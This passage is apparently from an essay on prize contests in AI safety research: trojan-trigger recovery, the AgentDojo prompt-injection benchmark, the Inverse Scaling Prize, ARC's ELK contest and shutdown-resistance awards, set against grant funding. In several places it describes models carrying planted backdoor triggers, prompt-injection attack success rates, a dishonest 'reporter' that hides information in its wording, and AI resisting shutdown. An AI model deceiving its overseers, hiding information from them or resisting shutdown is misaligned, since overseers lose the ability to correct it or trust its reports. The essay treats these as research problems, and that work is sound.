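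In the 2023 contest, entrants received the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers that produced them. Narek Maloyan and colleagues reported that the best methods recovered only about 16 percent of the planted triggers, about as many as an entrant could find by guessing sentences similar to the examples provided. But entrants could often find other inputs that produced the same outputs.

If the organisers had not known the original triggers, they could have mistaken these substitutes for them. A developer trying to remove the tampering may then block a substitute and leave the original trigger working. But the result applies only to faults like those the organisers planted. A model that learned to deceive its users during ordinary training might have no single trigger to find.

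### Prizes for benchmarks

SafeBench's judges had to predict from the entries which benchmark would be most useful, because there was no planted answer to check against. They awarded all eight prizes on offer, giving $50,000 each to three benchmarks and $20,000 each to five others.

Two of the $50,000 winners soon found users. One of them, AgentDojo, tests AI agents against prompt injections. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, used it on a model from Anthropic. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. When the institute added new attacks, the rate rose to 81 percent. The simulated tasks were still useful, but the original attacks had become a poor guide to the model's safety.

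Cybench, another of the winners, tests an AI system's ability to exploit security flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted it. By February 2026, less than two years after its release, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench's tasks, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish the strongest models.

It is unclear how much of this work the prize caused. AgentDojo and Cybench came out in 2024, well before the judges announced the winners in 2025, and academics have other reasons to publish benchmarks. A sponsor could hold back half of each prize for a year and pay it only if several developers had used the benchmark, but developers might prefer benchmarks that make their models look good.

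The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 and 2023, gave awards more sparingly. They wanted tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, because such tasks might reveal problems that would grow as AI advanced. In one winning task, the model had to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models were more likely to give the version they had memorised instead.

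The organisers could check the basic claim by running each task on models of different sizes, including private models that entrants could not test. Reviewers then judged how important, new and general the effect was. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each but withheld the $100,000 first prize and all the $20,000 second prizes. The payout was $55,000 from a pool of $250,000. A sponsor that withholds prizes saves money and maintains its standards, but future entrants may doubt that it will award all the prizes it advertises.

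The caution looks justified in hindsight. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the 11 winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks, while on six others it fell at first and then rose. The judges had correctly verified a pattern in the models they had, but they could not have determined whether it would continue, however carefully they checked.

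### Judging ideas by counterexample

In early 2022, ARC held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), asking for ideas that nobody could test directly. ARC imagined an AI that predicts what a camera will show in a room containing a diamond, and a "reporter" trained to answer questions about what that AI knows. An honest reporter would say whether the diamond is there, while what ARC calls a human simulator would say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers in training, but if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, only the honest one reports the theft.

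Entrants had to propose a way of training the reporter that would favour honesty. ARC's judges then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the proposed training would still produce the human simulator. To win a prize, a proposal only had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if a new one would defeat it.

One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers changed with the AI's internal state. An honest reporter's answers would change if the diamond vanished, even if the camera picture stayed the same. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state to choose at random among stories that a human viewer would find plausible. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best proposals in the group received only an honourable mention.

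A more successful group of proposals rewarded the reporter for giving answers that helped a second AI with some task. The reporter could, however, hide useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by limiting how the reporter could phrase its answers and requiring the answers to be consistent. ARC's counterexample to these versions was a reporter that hid information in its claims about facts nobody could check, such as events on the far side of the moon. These versions won prizes because the counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

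Under this method, a judge who rejects an idea must give a specific reason, which the entrant can examine. Confident writing would more easily impress a panel that only scored proposals for promise. However, an idea may still be wrong even if the judges find no counterexample. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research has to show that dangerous behaviour will not occur, even when someone tries to provoke it, and that this takes much stronger evidence than showing that a system can do something. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, he found none that cited independent verification of its main claim. The sample was small and he coded it alone, but it suggests that ARC had few outside checks it could use.

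The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it had not already considered, if the proposal was promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries. It also found that most explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its summary lists 16 people or teams under one strategy, making the reporter useful to another AI. ARC rewarded ideas it already knew, as its rules had said it would, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute.

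The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,330 each. The other 167 averaged about $1,220. A change in standards might explain part of the difference, but later entrants may also have been weaker, or have faced counterexamples that ARC published during the contest.

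### Two other alignment prizes

The AI Alignment Prize, which began in late 2017, accepted almost any new writing on alignment. Its organisers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, awarded $15,000 in the first round, which drew about 40 entries, and $20,000 in the fourth, which drew only ten. They ended the prize because participation had kept falling, even though the average reward per entry had risen from about $375 to $2,000. People who had good ideas ready may have submitted them early, so that later rounds depended on new work.

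The prize did reward some lasting work. Scott Garrabrant won in the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking the goal it stands for, and researchers still cite it. He might well have written it without the prize, since the reward came after the work and was small compared with a researcher's salary.

The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 set two narrower problems, including how to design an AI that does not resist being shut down. Three alignment researchers judged seven finalists from 118 entries. Elliott Thornley won with theorems about when an agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and later published on the subject in a philosophy journal. Other people can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but they still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real AI system, so a mathematical entry is only partly easier to verify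 than the ELK proposals.

### Prizes or grants

Entrants bore most of the risk in the ELK contest. If each of the 197 proposals took 20 hours, the $274,000 in prизes averaged about $70 an hour, a reasonable wage, but 141 proposals (72 percent) earned nothing. A grant-maker could have used the same money to pay three researchers about $91,000 each for a year, regardless of what they found.

Some people cannot afford to risk working for nothing, even when the average reward is good. Employed researchers and students with spare time can enter an ideas contest more easily than someone who needs to earn next month's rent.

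DARPA reduced the cost of taking part by giving each finalist $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in AI model credits for the final. Before the semifinal, it gave small businesses $1 million awards that worked much like grants and, according to DARPA, replaced a planned track of government research contracts. The staged design let the agency stop paying teams that did badly, and no team had to work for two years in the hope of a single prize. It also helped small teams stay in the contest. FuzzingBrain's team, one of the smallest, came fourth.

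Both contests involved duplicated work. Chin and colleagues found that every AI Cyber Challenge finalist had separately built much of the same infrastructure, such as software to track and limit spending on AI models. DARPA could have supplied a shared version, leaving the teams to compete on finding and repairing flaws. Fullerton and McAfee's case for admitting few entrants is strongest when every entrant must repeat such work. In the ELK contest, when ARC received several similar proposals, it could publish a counterexample so that later entrants did not repeat a failed idea. A grant-maker can avoid more of the overlap because it sees the plans before anyone does the work.

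At least one ELK entrant shared credit despite the competition. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple, who had won $5,000, says that an earlier comment by Scott Viteri made him about twice as likely to think of his idea. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money and believed that ARC had done so. This worked because Dalrymple was generous and the idea was easy to trace. A sponsor could encourage such sharing by asking winners whose work helped them and setting aside part of the prize for those people.

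Finding talented people may be more useful to a sponsor than the entries. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 in the first round of ELK and shared another $5,000, later became ARC's head. But he already worked at OpenAI, and several other winners were established researchers, so the contest was partly a way for ARC to see how well people in the field understood its problem. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

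Unsuccessful entrants can benefit too. Another commenter said he had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but had learned some basics of modern machine learning along the way. Rejected grant applicants usually learn less, since they stop after writing a proposal. But a prize makes no provision for entrants after the contest. A sponsor that mainly wants to bring people into safety research could offer the best entrants grants to continue, including some whose ideas had failed in an interesting way.
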